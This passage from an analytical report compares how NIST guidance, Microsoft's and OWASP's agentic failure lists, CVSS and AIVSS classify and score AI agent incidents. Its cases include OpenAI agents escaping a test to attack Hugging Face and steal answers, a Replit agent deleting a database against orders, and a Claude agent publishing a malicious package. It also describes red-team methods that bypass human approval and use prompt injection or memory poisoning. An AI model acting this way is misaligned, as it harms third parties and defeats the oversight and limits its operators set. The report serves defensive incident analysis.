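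ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* mentions that the agencies may cover agentic AI in future phases. For now, a business that only uses agents may apply the practices, but they contain little about attacks on those agents.

### NIST's plan for two kinds of guidance

NIST is also planning broader guidance, which would cover attacks on AI systems and harm those systems cause. The plan is in NIST Internal Report 8621, which came out of a workshop on 14 May 2026 with more than 400 participants. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants discussed the need for consistent terms for classifying incidents. They also noted that incidents are hard to reproduce because AI systems can produce different outputs under similar conditions.

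MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes the proposed split in NIST's planned update to SP 800-61, the agency's main guide to handling security incidents. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems. Part B, which NIST describes only as possible, would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. The practices on control incidents are a separate document for the special case of highly capable agents in training and evaluation.

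NIST's slides for the workshop explain the reasoning behind this using two categories. In "AI under attack", someone compromises the security of an AI system, and the AI is the object. In the other category, the AI is the subject, and its use or failure causes harm "aside from compromise of security properties".

This wording is awkward for the Hugging Face case. The incident doesn't belong in the first category, because nobody attacked OpenAI's models. It belongs in the second, and Part B would apply to OpenAI, if NIST meant the security of the AI system itself, as it presumably did. A broader reading would rule out the second category too, because the harm consisted of compromised security. The ordinary guide would serve Hugging Face better, since the agents attacked servers that happened to belong to an AI company.

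Part B, as described, would also group misuse, such as a criminal using an agent to break into a company, with malfunction, such as an agent breaking in unprompted. The control-incident definition separates the two. Grouping them could help in the first days after an attack, because a victim in Hugging Face's position could use the guidance without knowing whether a criminal was involved. But it would make it harder to count later how often agents had acted without orders.

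Another talk at the workshop, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026), suggests a more flexible approach. It describes AI as having different roles in different events, such as the target of an attack or a deceiver working for the attacker or the defender. One incident can involve several roles, so an investigator wouldn't have to classify the Hugging Face incident as either an attack or a malfunction. The record could state that OpenAI's agents were the source and Hugging Face's servers were the target.

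### The package that Anthropic's agent published

How to classify a case from Anthropic depends heavily on the meaning of "uninstructed". During a security evaluation, one of the company's Claude agents published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python packages. TechRadar reports that a security vendor and 14 other systems installed it. The models had been told that they were in an offline simulation, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner had left the test machines connected to the live internet.

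The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes Anthropic's tests in more detail. Like OpenAI's agents, Claude had to find a flag. Its instructions stated that there was no internet access and set no limits on what it could reach, so it treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise.

The agent was clearly the source of the harm, but it is debatable whether its action was uninstructed. Publishing a package could count as following the literal instructions of the operator, Anthropic, which asked for a way to the flag and ruled nothing out. But the action was uninstructed if judged by Anthropic's intent, because nobody there meant to send malicious code to strangers. The agent had been told that nothing around it was real, which supports the view that it was following instructions.

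The classification should depend on which limits the agent broke, not just the operator's literal words. OpenAI also told its agents to find flags, and if a broad goal authorised every means of reaching it, the attack on Hugging Face would count as instructed too. But OpenAI's agents got past a barrier the company had put up, while Anthropic had only described a barrier, so its agent had none to get past.

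Claude's package did still violate the implicit policy that a test should not harm real people. The agencies' examples of control incidents also include an agent exploiting a weakness introduced by human error, and an internet connection left open by mistake is close to that. The PyPI case is therefore probably a control incident, though it is much weaker evidence than the Hugging Face case that an agent will defy its operator. Even so, the Institute for Security and Technology sees the same pattern in both companies' incidents, with a model pursuing its goal after its own reasoning had flagged a problem.

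The distinction affects what each company should fix first. Anthropic could have prevented its incident by disconnecting the test machines or giving the agent accurate instructions. OpenAI had tried to keep its agents offline, but they found a new way to get online the day after the company restarted its tests.

None of this makes much difference to the owners of the 15 systems. Like the users of postmark-mcp, they needed to remove the package and check what it had done, and an entry in a list of malicious packages would help them more than a CVE number. It was a cybersecurity incident for them as soon as the package ran, and would still be one if Anthropic and the agencies decided that the agent had only followed its instructions.

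## Sorting by mechanism: Microsoft's and OWASP's lists

The CVE list has no entry for the Replit deletion and covers only parts of the Hugging Face break-in. The lists that Microsoft published in April 2025 and OWASP published that December can cover both incidents, because they sort agent failures by how they happen, whether or not a product had a flaw.

### Microsoft's taxonomy of 2025

Microsoft's AI Red Team attacks the company's own AI systems to find weaknesses. According to *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (Microsoft, 2025), the team began its list of failure modes with failures it had found in Microsoft's agents, then checked the list with other parts of the company and interviewed outside developers.

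In *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, Bryan, Severi and colleagues divide their 27 failure modes in two ways. They separate security failures, which compromise the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, from safety failures, which typically harm users or society. They also separate novel failures, which occur only with agents, from existing ones, which also occur in other AI systems but matter more when the system can act.

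| | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | 4 modes, such as putting a goal ahead of people's safety | 6 modes, such as an impostor joining a group of agents |
| Existing | 7 modes, such as misinterpreting instructions | 10 modes, such as indirect prompt injection |

The security half includes failures without an attacker, such as excessive agency, in which an agent with too little direction does more than anyone expected. In the example, a manager asks an agent for advice about a struggling employee, and the agent uses its access to the personnel system to fire them. The safety half has a similar example, in which an agent adding entries to a database runs short of space and deletes all the old ones. In both examples, an agent with broad access does something drastic during a legitimate task, so the same incident could easily be classified in either half.

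Bryan and colleagues separate a failure from its effects. They describe eight effects, including denial of service, harm to users and impact outside the intended environment. The separation is sensible, since one mechanism can have many consequences. But the effects don't help much in telling the mechanisms apart, because all six novel security modes have the same six potential effects.

### The update of June 2026

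The first version was largely a forecast. For the second, the red team could draw on twelve months of attacks on agents already in use. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* adds seven modes:

- **Agentic supply chain compromise:** a third-party component contains plain-language instructions that change what the agent does.
- **Goal hijacking:** instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent's final goal.
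- **Inter-agent trust escalation:** a compromised agent claims a false identity or extra permissions, and the agent coordinating the work doesn't check.
- **Computer-use visual attack:** hidden text or images manipulate an agent that works through a graphical interface.
- **Session context contamination:** information that an attacker plants early in a long session biases later steps.
- **MCP and plugin abuse:** an attacker exploits the protocols that connect agents to tools, for example with a server that overrides a trusted one.
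- **Capability or architecture disclosure:** the agent reveals its tools, its instructions or the rules for when it must ask a human.

Two of these come fairly directly from the red team's results. Planting information early and escalating in small steps worked well and was hard to detect because no single step looked wrong. Many of the most damaging attacks also depended on learning how the agent was set up, which the testers could often do just by asking it.

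The weakness they exploited most consistently, human approval, was already on the 2025 list. They got around it by wearing people down with requests or by splitting a harmful action into steps that each seemed too minor to review. In several tests, an outside input led to a serious result, such as data theft, with no human involvement after the agent had started. Microsoft reports these frequencies in words ("very high"), so it is hard to tell how much more common one weakness was than another.

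Other additions reflect changes in the products. MCP had become the usual way to connect models to tools, and MCP-related software received 99 CVE numbers in 2025. Agents that operate graphical interfaces had also moved from research into everyday use.

All seven additions describe attacks or, in the case of disclosure, something that helps an attacker. The update is therefore more useful for classifying cases like EchoLeak than the Replit deletion. This is probably a result of the method, because people whose job is to attack agents are less likely to see one delete a database unprompted while working on a customer's project.

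### OWASP's ten categories

More than 100 people contributed to the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, according to OWASP (2025). The codes begin with ASI, for Agentic Security Initiative, the OWASP group behind the list. These definitions combine the short ones in Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* with the evidence that Kumar and colleagues require before they give a code to an incident in their registry:

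- **ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack:** an attacker's instructions or content redirect what the agent is trying to do.
- **ASI02, Tool Misuse and Exploitation:** the agent uses a legitimate tool unsafely, within the privileges it has.
- **ASI03, Identity and Privilege Abuse:** an attacker or agent abuses credentials, roles or delegated authority.
- **ASI04, Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities:** a plugin, MCP server, package, model or update is malicious, or someone has tampered with it.
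- **ASI05, Unexpected Code Execution:** code runs where it should not have been able to, which includes escapes from a sandbox.
- **ASI06, Memory and Context Poisoning:** corrupted content in the agent's memory or document stores affects its later decisions.
- **ASI07, Insecure Inter-Agent Communication:** someone forges, alters, intercepts or replays messages between agents.
- **ASI08, Cascading Failures:** one fault spreads across agents, tools or workflows.
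- **ASI09, Human-Agent Trust Exploitation:** a person trusts an agent's false or misleading output and does something harmful because of it.
- **ASI10, Rogue Agents:** an agent behaves harmfully or deceptively outside its intended role.

Agreement between the two lists is weaker evidence than it might seem, because Pete Bryan, who led Microsoft's taxonomy, also sat on the expert board that reviewed OWASP's list.

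OWASP's categories overlap because they describe different parts of an event. ASI04 covers where the problem came from, ASI02 what the agent did, and ASI08 how far the damage spread. OWASP's own examples can fit more than one category. In *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026) illustrates ASI02 with an attacker who tricks an agent into treating valid records as old, so that it deletes them and sends the data to outsiders. This attack also fits ASI01, because the attacker's text redirected the agent. Help Net Security reports that OWASP links prompt injection to six of the ten categories. Kumar and colleagues handle the overlap by allowing several codes per record, with one marked as primary, and most of their records need more than one.

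### Placing four incidents

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) uses three of the four incidents as examples: EchoLeak for ASI01, Amazon Q for ASI02 and Replit for ASI10. Under the registry's evidence rules, EchoLeak gets the same category, Amazon Q gets a different one and Replit gets two.

| Incident | OWASP category | Microsoft category |
|---|---|---|
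| EchoLeak | ASI01, because a stranger's email turned Copilot from answering a question to collecting secrets | Indirect prompt injection (existing, security), because Copilot followed instructions in content it had retrieved |
| Replit deletion | ASI02, because the agent ran destructive commands with access it already had; also ASI10, because it had orders to change nothing | Excessive agency (existing, security), because the agent went well beyond what its user expected |
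| Amazon Q compromise | ASI04, because an outsider tampered with an official release | Agentic supply chain compromise (added in 2026), because the release carried instructions for an agent |
| Hugging Face break-in | ASI10, because the agents left their test and attacked another company; also ASI03 for the leaked credentials and ASI05 for the code they ran on its servers | Insufficient isolation (existing, security), because the agents reached systems outside the test; also prioritization leading to user safety issues (novel, safety), because they put the flag ahead of other people's systems |

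EchoLeak is the easiest to place, though it arguably also fits ASI06, because the attacker's email was corrupted content that sat in a mailbox until Copilot's search retrieved it and it affected a later answer. A stricter reader would keep ASI06 for lasting changes, such as Sotiropoulos's example of text planted in the long-term memory of Google's Gemini, which was still affecting its behaviour weeks later. In Microsoft's list, a reader could add goal hijacking, because the update separates the attacker's way in from the attempt to change the agent's goal.

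For Replit, the choice between ASI02 and ASI10 depends on what counts as permission. Galileo's *OWASP ASI02* gives "deleting valuable data" as an example of tool misuse, provided the agent stays within its authorised privileges, and includes misalignment among the causes. Replit's agent had access to the live database, but Lemkin had told it to change nothing. ASI02 alone would fit if permission depends only on the limits that software enforces, but ASI10 would also apply if it depends on the user's orders too.

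The classification also depends on which account the reader uses. Sotiropoulos says the agent invented a maintenance task, deleted Replit's own production database and then hid what it had done, which sounds very much like a rogue agent. In SaaStr's account, the agent deleted Lemkin's database after some queries returned empty results, which sounds more like a mistake. The evidence for concealment is also weak.

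Microsoft's categories have the same problem. Excessive agency is a safer choice for the Replit incident than the mode about putting a goal first. That mode's example, an agent that deletes old entries to make room for new ones, looks closely similar, but there is no evidence that Replit's agent sacrificed the data for some other goal.

OWASP's placement of Amazon Q under ASI02 is hard to defend. Sotiropoulos and colleagues use the incident as an example of agents turning legitimate tools to destructive ends, but no agent ever received the prompt, so the misuse the hacker intended never happened. ASI04 describes what did happen. Microsoft's new supply-chain mode isn't a perfect match either, because Microsoft contrasts it with older supply-chain attacks that deliver malicious code, and the Amazon release contained both malicious code and a prompt.

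The Hugging Face break-in needs several codes, but ASI10 is clearly the main one. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10* includes reward hacking in the category, in which an agent games the measure of its success. Stealing the answers to a test is a good example. However, security analysts disagree about the word "rogue". Truesec questions it because OpenAI seems to have let its agents work for several days without human supervision, and Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* blames governance.

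Their objection doesn't rule out ASI10, which is about how an agent behaves, regardless of who should have been supervising it. But a company that saw only that code might examine the model and never ask about supervision. Microsoft's "insufficient isolation" is more helpful here because it identifies something the operator could have done better.

None of these categories describes the incident from Hugging Face's side, because they are about the agents, and those were OpenAI's.

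### Harm, responsibility and repair

Two incidents with the same OWASP code can have very different results. ASI04 covers the Amazon Q release, which apparently harmed nobody, and postmark-mcp, which probably exposed private email. The effects in Microsoft's list don't show what happened in an incident either, because they are consequences a failure *could* have.

The categories also don't identify who was responsible. The PocketOS deletion fits ASI03, since the agent used a token that its owner had created for another purpose. Cursor, Anthropic, Railway and Crane could all accept that classification and still disagree about who should have prevented the deletion.

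A code also doesn't show whether a fix exists. EchoLeak is still classified as ASI01, even though Microsoft has closed the route by which data could leave Copilot. Both lists include remedies, such as narrower permissions and stronger proof of an agent's identity, but these are general advice for people building agents and don't show whether a particular product is safe to use today.

Microsoft and OWASP built their lists mainly for threat modelling, which means examining a design for what could go wrong before anything has happened, rather than for classifying incidents. Microsoft calls its updated taxonomy "a threat modeling tool, not a compliance checklist". It tells developers to ask, for each failure mode, whether it could occur in their system, under what conditions, and whether they have a control that would detect or prevent it. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*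 recommends using OWASP's ten categories in the same way. EchoLeak is as useful an example for this purpose as an attack with a thousand victims. OWASP has a separate system, AIVSS, for rating severity.

The Replit case supports this defence. According to Help Net Security, OWASP points out that the permissions behind the unprovoked deletion are the same ones an attacker would exploit through prompt injection. A developer who restricts them guards against both, without having to decide between ASI02 (tool misuse) and ASI10 (rogue agents). The choice matters only when someone counts incidents by category. If one analyst files Replit under ASI02 and another under ASI10, their totals will differ even though they agree on the facts.

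The other purpose is to provide a common vocabulary. In OWASP's press release, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity praises the list as "a shared language of the major risks". An engineer at one company can now write "ASI04" and expect an engineer at another to understand it. But some terms are still unsettled. The first category is "Agent Behavior Hijacking" in the same press release but "Agent Goal Hijack" in the list. Microsoft's "goal hijacking" is narrower than OWASP's, because it covers only instructions that seem to fit the task and do not fully compromise the agent. An incident report that uses "goal hijacking" should therefore name the list the term comes from.

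## Scoring agent harms with CVSS and AIVSS

A category such as ASI01 identifies how an agent failed, but not how badly. Security teams mostly rank flaws by CVSS score, and OWASP has built AIVSS, an extension of CVSS for agents. Both are meant to rate severity, which people often confuse with risk and realised loss.

Severity is how much damage a flaw could do if somebody exploited it. Risk also depends on how likely exploitation is and on what a particular organisation has to lose. Realised loss is the damage someone has suffered. The missing check in the invoicing program is equally severe everywhere. The risk is higher for a practice that puts its invoices on the open internet than for one that keeps them on an internal network, and only the practice in Leeds has suffered a loss.

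FIRST, the non-profit organisation that owns CVSS, excludes monetary losses, the number of customers and threats to life from the system and expects organisations to weigh them separately.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the chance that attackers will try to exploit a flaw within 30 days, but these estimates can mislead. EchoLeak's score was below 0.4% in July 2025, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). By November 2026 it was 7.17%, higher than for about 94% of flaws (GCVE, 2025). Microsoft had fixed Copilot before both dates, so any attempt to exploit EchoLeak should have failed.

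### How EchoLeak got two scores

Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3 (critical). NIST, which runs the US National Vulnerability Database, scored it 7.5 (high). Both used CVSS 3.1, in which the scorer answers eight questions. Every answer except the one about scope has a numerical value.

| Question | Microsoft | NIST |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (where the attacker can be) | Network, 0.85 | Network, 0.85 |
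| Attack complexity | Low, 0.77 | Low, 0.77 |
| Privileges required | None, 0.85 | None, 0.85 |
| User interaction | None, 0.85 | None, 0.85 |
| Scope | Changed | Unchanged |
| Confidentiality loss | High, 0.56 | High, 0.56 |
| Integrity loss | Low, 0.22 | None, 0 |
| Availability loss | None, 0 | None, 0 |

Scorers publish their answers as a string of abbreviations called a vector, in the same order as the table. GCVE lists both Microsoft's and NIST's vectors. After the version number, both start with the same four answers, `AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N`. Microsoft's continues with `S:C/C:H/I:L/A:N`, and NIST's with `S:U/C:H/I:N/A:N`.

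NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* sets out the calculation. The first four answers give an exploitability sub-score, which is the same for both organisations:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887

The three losses are then combined so that each further loss adds less than it would alone:

- Microsoft: 1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0) = 0.6568
- NIST: 1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0) × (1 − 0) = 0.56

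The impact sub-score depends on scope. If scope is unchanged, the formula multiplies the combined loss by 6.42. If it has changed, the formula is longer, though its last term is close to zero here:

- Microsoft: 7.52 × (0.6568 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.6568 − 0.02)¹⁵ = 4.717
- NIST: 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595

The last step adds the two sub-scores, multiplies the sum by 1.08 if scope has changed, caps it at 10 and rounds up to one decimal place:

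- Microsoft: 1.08 × (4.717 + 3.887) = 9.29, which rounds up to 9.3
- NIST: 3.595 + 3.887 = 7.48, which rounds up to 7.5

The whole difference comes from two judgements, and scope matters more than integrity.

| Scope | Integrity loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | None | 7.5 (NIST) |
| Unchanged | Low | 8.2 |
| Changed | None | 8.6 |
| Changed | Low | 9.3 (Microsoft) |

Scope changes when the damage reaches something that a different security authority controls. In FIRST's example, a database that only one application uses counts as part of that application. Copilot leaked emails and files that people also use without Copilot, which supports Microsoft's answer. The record doesn't include either organization's reasons, but NIST may have treated Microsoft 365 as a single system. On integrity, Microsoft may have counted the attacker's influence over Copilot's reply, while NIST may have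 reasoned that the attack altered no stored data.

Both organisations answered that the attack needed no user interaction, which is also debatable. Nothing happened until the employee asked Copilot a question, and FIRST's definition of "required" covers any action a user must take before the attack can work. Answering "required" (a value of 0.62) would reduce Microsoft's score to 8.2 and NIST's to 6.5, a medium rating.

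Microsoft's full vector also records the state of the flaw at the time: exploit code was unproven, an official fix was available and the report was confirmed. Together, these values lower the score from 9.3 to 8.1, which is below the critical range. But suppliers typically publish only the base score, which excludes them.

This sort of disagreement is common. In NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Microsoft Corporation as of 07/18/2025* (2025), the two organisations agree on 82.2% of the answers, apparently 263 out of 320. On EchoLeak they agreed on six out of eight, and the other two raised the flaw's rating from high to critical.

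### What CVSS 4.0 changes

CVSS 4.0 removes the Scope metric, which the security company Sysdig describes as one of the least understood metrics and a cause of inconsistent scores. Scorers instead rate the damage to the vulnerable system and to other systems separately, with three ratings for each. Microsoft and NIST could still disagree about where Copilot's boundary lies, but their vectors would show which system each thought was harmed.

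*Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0* also adds a metric for attack requirements and splits user interaction into passive and active. "Passive" might fit an attack in which an employee asks Copilot an ordinary question and never notices the attacker's email.

The calculation is also different. According to OWASP, experts sorted the possible vectors into groups of similar severity and gave each group a score. The calculator looks up the group's score and subtracts a little if the flaw's vector is less severe than the worst one in the group.

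FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* also includes supplemental metrics, such as physical safety and how hard it is to recover. These add information but do not change the score.

### An attempt to score the Replit deletion

The Replit deletion has no CVE record, so it has no published score. The impact metrics in CVSS 3.1 are fairly easy to work out. The agent disclosed nothing, so the confidentiality impact is none. It deleted live records, so the integrity impact is high. Availability is less clear, because FIRST applies that metric to the component rather than to its data, and an empty database still answers queries. But Lemkin's app was without its data for about a day, so a rating of "high" is defensible.

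The other half describes where an attacker is, how much effort the attack takes, what privileges the attacker starts with and whether they need someone else to act. Lemkin's case had no attacker, so these questions have no true answers. A scorer has to invent an attacker, and the score depends on the details they choose. The scores below all assume unchanged scope.

| Invented attacker | Complexity | Privileges | User interaction | Score |
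|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger who can make the agent delete data at will | Low | None | None | 9.1 |
| A member of the customer's app who plants text and waits for the owner to use the agent | Low | Low | Required | 7.3 |
| The agent itself, which already has full control of the database | Low | High | None | 6.5 |

Even 6.5 may be too high. Under FIRST's rules, scorers count only the increase in access, or other negative outcome, that results from successful exploitation. Replit's agent could already delete the database, so it gained no access. The lost data was a negative outcome, but nobody had exploited anything. A strict scorer would therefore rate all three losses as "none", and the formula would give 0. That is probably the most faithful reading of the rules, but the score would be useless to a customer who has lost a database.

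The second row is the best choice for scoring the shared database as a flaw, though nobody has shown that such an attack works on Replit.

### Other difficulties with agents

Agents don't behave the same way every time, which can make attack complexity hard to rate. FIRST rates it as low if an attacker can expect repeatable success, and as high if success depends on conditions beyond their control. A prompt injection that works one time in five could be rated high because the attacker can't control when it works, or low because the attacker can send five emails. Rating the complexity as high would lower Microsoft's score for EchoLeak from 9.3 to 7.5. For failures without an attacker, a failure rate would be more informative than either rating. That rate can also depend heavily on the harness, as it did for OpenAI's agents, and CVSS has no field for recording this.

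Severity also depends on what people allow an agent to do. FIRST tells scorers to assume a reasonable worst case across all deployments, and leaves each customer to adjust the score for its own environment. This works for a program that does much the same job everywhere. An agent framework might sort recipes for one customer and run the payroll for another, so the worst-case score for any serious flaw is close to the maximum. The customer knows what its agent can reach, but the supplier usually sets the score in the CVE record.

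Harm that builds up over several steps is hard to score because each step may look minor. PocketOS's agent read a file, found a valid token and sent one delete request. FIRST limits the impact to a final outcome that the scorer is confident an attacker can achieve. Here, the scorer would have to predict that an agent with a login problem would look for a token and use it to delete a volume.

CVSS 3.1 also does not distinguish reversible deletions from permanent ones. Replit and Railway both recovered the data, but the availability rating could have been "high" even if they had not, because that rating covers both outages that end with the attack and outages that persist. OWASP suggests using the recovery metric in CVSS 4.0 to show how hard it is to undo an agent's actions, but that metric is supplemental and does not affect the score.

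CVSS only partly covers harm to third parties. The PocketOS deletion left car rental firms without their bookings. Version 3.1 scores only the most severely affected component, and version 4.0 rates the impact on other systems separately, but both measure only damage to systems. Neither score includes the time a clerk spends rebuilding bookings from payment receipts.

Finally, a flaw can cause damage that continues after it is patched. Ruflo, formerly Claude Flow, is an open-source platform that runs groups of agents for the coding tools Codex and Claude Code. Noma Security found a flaw, CVE-2026-59726, that let attackers run code on a Ruflo installation without logging in. SC Media's *Maximum severity vulnerability in Ruflo AI platform allows memory tampering* reports a CVSS score of 10. Attackers could take the keys for AI providers' services, read stored conversations and change the agents'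 memory, which would affect later answers.

Noma disclosed the flaw on 30 June 2026, and Ruflo released a fix within 24 hours. The fix closes the entry point but doesn't remove false memories. Users also need to check the memory for tampering, replace their credentials and rebuild the software from a clean copy.

SC Media calls this a new class of risk. Intruders have long left backdoors that survive a patch, but a poisoned memory is harder to find than an unauthorized program because it may be one false sentence among thousands of true ones. CVSS 3.1 can't reflect this because the base score is already at its maximum, and the optional adjustment for an official fix lowers the score even if the agents' memory is still poisoned.

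### How AIVSS 0.8 works

The Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) is based on the idea that an agent's abilities make ordinary flaws more dangerous. OWASP gives the example of an SQL injection, which is dangerous in a passive reporting tool but much worse in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor.

OWASP released the current version of AIVSS, v0.8, on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). It had planned to follow version 0.5 with version 1.0, but version 1.0 does not seem to have come out by early December.

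The scorer starts with a CVSS 4.0 base score and rates ten features of the agent as 0, 0.5 or 1. The sum of these ratings determines how much of the gap between the base score and 10 the agent fills:

- Uplift = (10 − base score) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier
- AIVSS = (base score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are using the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if there is no known exploit. OWASP makes 0.97 the default because an agent exploit is often text that an attacker can reuse immediately. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent protections, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. The default is 1, and the scorer needs evidence to choose a lower value.

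EchoLeak is an example of this scoring. Its record has no CVSS 4.0 score, but it would score 8.7 under NIST's answers, which include a high confidentiality loss and no other damage. The ratings for Copilot below are one reasonable reading of OWASP's definitions.

| Factor | What earns a full point | Copilot in EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acting in live or critical systems without human approval | 0, because it only searched and replied |
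| Tools | Broad tools with high authority | 0, because its access was read-only |
| Language | Plain-language prompts that directly drive tools and plans | 0.5, because it used them for questions and retrieval |
| Context | Broad signals from its surroundings that drive its decisions | 0.5, because files and messages shaped only its replies |
| Non-determinism | High variation with weak guards | 0.5, because replies varied but several filters limited them |
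| Opacity | No way to trace why it acted | 0.5, because the model's reasoning was hard to inspect |
| Persistence | Memory that lasts across sessions | 0.5, because the attack needed only one conversation |
| Identity | Taking on other roles or crossing between customers | 0, because it worked for one user |
| Multi-agent | Complex coordination with other agents | 0 |
| Self-modification | Changing its tools or control flow, or generating and running code | 0 |

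The factor sum is 2.5. With the default multipliers, the uplift is 1.3 × 0.25 × 0.97 = 0.32, and the final score is 9.0, which is rated critical.

Other scorers might give Copilot a full point for non-determinism, since its guards failed, or nothing for persistence. These changes wouldn't matter much, because with a base score of 8.7, the ten ratings can only move the result between 8.7 and 10.0. The ratings matter far more for mild flaws. In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually shifts an online assistant's goal so that it gives inaccurate answers, and the ratings raise the score from 2.1 to 7.1.

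### What changed after version 0.5

Version 0.5 averaged the CVSS score and the factor sum, then applied the threat multiplier, so a severe flaw could end up with a score lower than its CVSS score. In one example, an attacker adds malicious code to an open-source library and takes over any machine that starts an agent using it. The CVSS score was 9.3, the factor sum was 1.0 and the final score was 5.0. OWASP defended the low score at the time, arguing that the agent was only the victim and its abilities added little to the harm.

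Version 0.8 scores the same attack at 9.7. Most of the increase comes from the new formula, which would have given 9.4 even with the old factor sum. The factor sum also rose, from 1.0 to 6.5. Some of the new points describe the attack more than the agent. For example, OWASP gives a full point for non-determinism because the backdoor's trigger may be probabilistic. If the scheme's own designers can change the factor sum that much for one scenario, two companies scoring the same agent could easily disagree.

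The new version also added the mitigation factor, cut the threat multiplier for flaws with no known exploit from a suggested 0.91 to 0.5, and replaced goal-driven planning with natural-language control in the list of factors.

### Overlapping factors and untested weights

Several of the factors tend to occur together. Almost any agent built on a language model is somewhat unpredictable and hard to inspect, so it scores points for both. In OWASP's ten worked examples, opacity always scores a full point and non-determinism scores at least half a point. The factor sums range only from 6.5 to 9.5.

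As a result, the final scores are close together. CVSS rates three of the ten examples critical, while AIVSS rates seven critical and the other three high. OWASP tells users to treat differences within a band as equivalent, so a security team with these ten problems would have seven tied for first priority.

OWASP justifies a "weighted, multi-factor scoring approach" on the grounds that agent risks are closely connected. But connected factors make double counting more likely, and the ten factors all have the same weight.

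OWASP also reports no test of the weights against real incidents. It describes the lowest mitigation factor, 0.67, as a provisional value that the designers agreed on, and plans to adjust it as organisations report their experience. In December 2025 OWASP surveyed its contributors, but asked them to rank the ten risks, not the factors. They ranked goal and instruction manipulation among the top three, although the example for that risk has the lowest AIVSS score. They ranked cascading failures near the bottom, although the example for that risk scores 9.4. This mismatch is only weak evidence against the weights, because each score is for a single invented scenario.

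CVSS has better support than AIVSS. Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, had 12 of the experts who maintain CVSS compare 66 vectors, which covered 90% of the flaws in the National Vulnerability Database. They combined the experts' judgements and found the scores closest to those of CVSS version 3.1 that were consistent with them. The two sets of scores differed by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most. This supports the formula as a summary of expert opinion, though the experts could be wrong about how much damage flaws do. There seems to be no comparable study of AIVSS.

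OWASP warns that the scores show only order, not distance, so the step from 5 to 6 may not equal the step from 9 to 10, and users should not average them. Yet the AIVSS formula adds and multiplies CVSS scores and factor ratings as though the distances were meaningful.

### Scoring a flaw or a deployment

A CVSS base score describes a flaw wherever it occurs, but most AIVSS factors describe how a particular agent is set up. Two companies with the same flawed product could get different AIVSS scores because only one lets the agent act without approval. OWASP accepts this difference, and when the uplift is much larger than the base score, it advises restricting the agent's tools, memory or autonomy instead of focusing on a patch.

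This is sensible advice for a company that runs an agent, but it makes AIVSS unsuitable for a CVE record, because a supplier can't know how every customer has set up its product.

OWASP goes further and says that in such cases, a patch alone would not materially reduce the AIVSS risk. This is odd for a vulnerability score, but it follows from the formula, because the factors can still produce a high result even if the base score falls to 0.

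Operational failures often have no vulnerability to score. OWASP's reporting format requires a CVSS 4.0 vector, so the Replit deletion doesn't fit. A scorer could get around this by using a vector with no impact, which has a base score of 0. The AIVSS score would then be the factor sum times the two multipliers.

Replit's agent would get full points for autonomy, tools, language, non-determinism and self-modification, since it wrote and ran code. With half points for context, opacity and persistence, the factor sum is 6.5. The default threat multiplier gives a score of 6.3, or medium. But the multiplier depends on how far attackers have developed an exploit. CVSS scores also depend on facts about an attacker, and this incident had no attacker or exploit. A scorer who chose "no known exploit" would get 3.3, or low.

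This calculation does not include the deletion, so Replit's agent would have received the same score the day before it happened, and for customers who lost nothing.

OWASP offers a partial answer by treating a rogue agent as the result of failures in access control, traceability and goal enforcement, rather than as a vulnerability in its own right. A scorer could therefore rate those failures. In the Replit incident, the obvious candidate is the agent's access to the shared database, but rating that access returns the scorer to the three invented attackers.

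The gap is surprising because OWASP's own list of risks includes failures without an attacker, such as an agent that takes a request to clear a cache as permission to delete the root directory. One of the ten worked examples, a logging defect, has no attacker either, so OWASP scores it by assuming an ordinary user whose actions go unlogged.

### Decision trees

Another approach, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), uses a decision tree instead of a numeric score. People answer a few questions, each with a small set of possible answers, and their answers lead to a decision such as waiting for the next routine update or acting at once. A supplier and a customer can use different trees because they make different decisions.

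CISA uses CVE records to publish its answers to three of the questions. For EchoLeak, they are "none" for exploitation, "yes" for whether an attacker could automate the attack, and "total" for technical impact. According to OpenCVE, technical impact was "partial" when the record came out on 11 June 2025. GCVE dates the current answers to 14 June. A decision tree makes disputed judgements easier to see, though it doesn't remove them, because anyone can understand a change from "partial" to "total", but only someone who can read the vectors can understand the difference between 7.5 and 9.3.

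AIVSS 0.8 does not include a decision tree. OWASP is separately drafting one, based on SSVC, for use with the scores.

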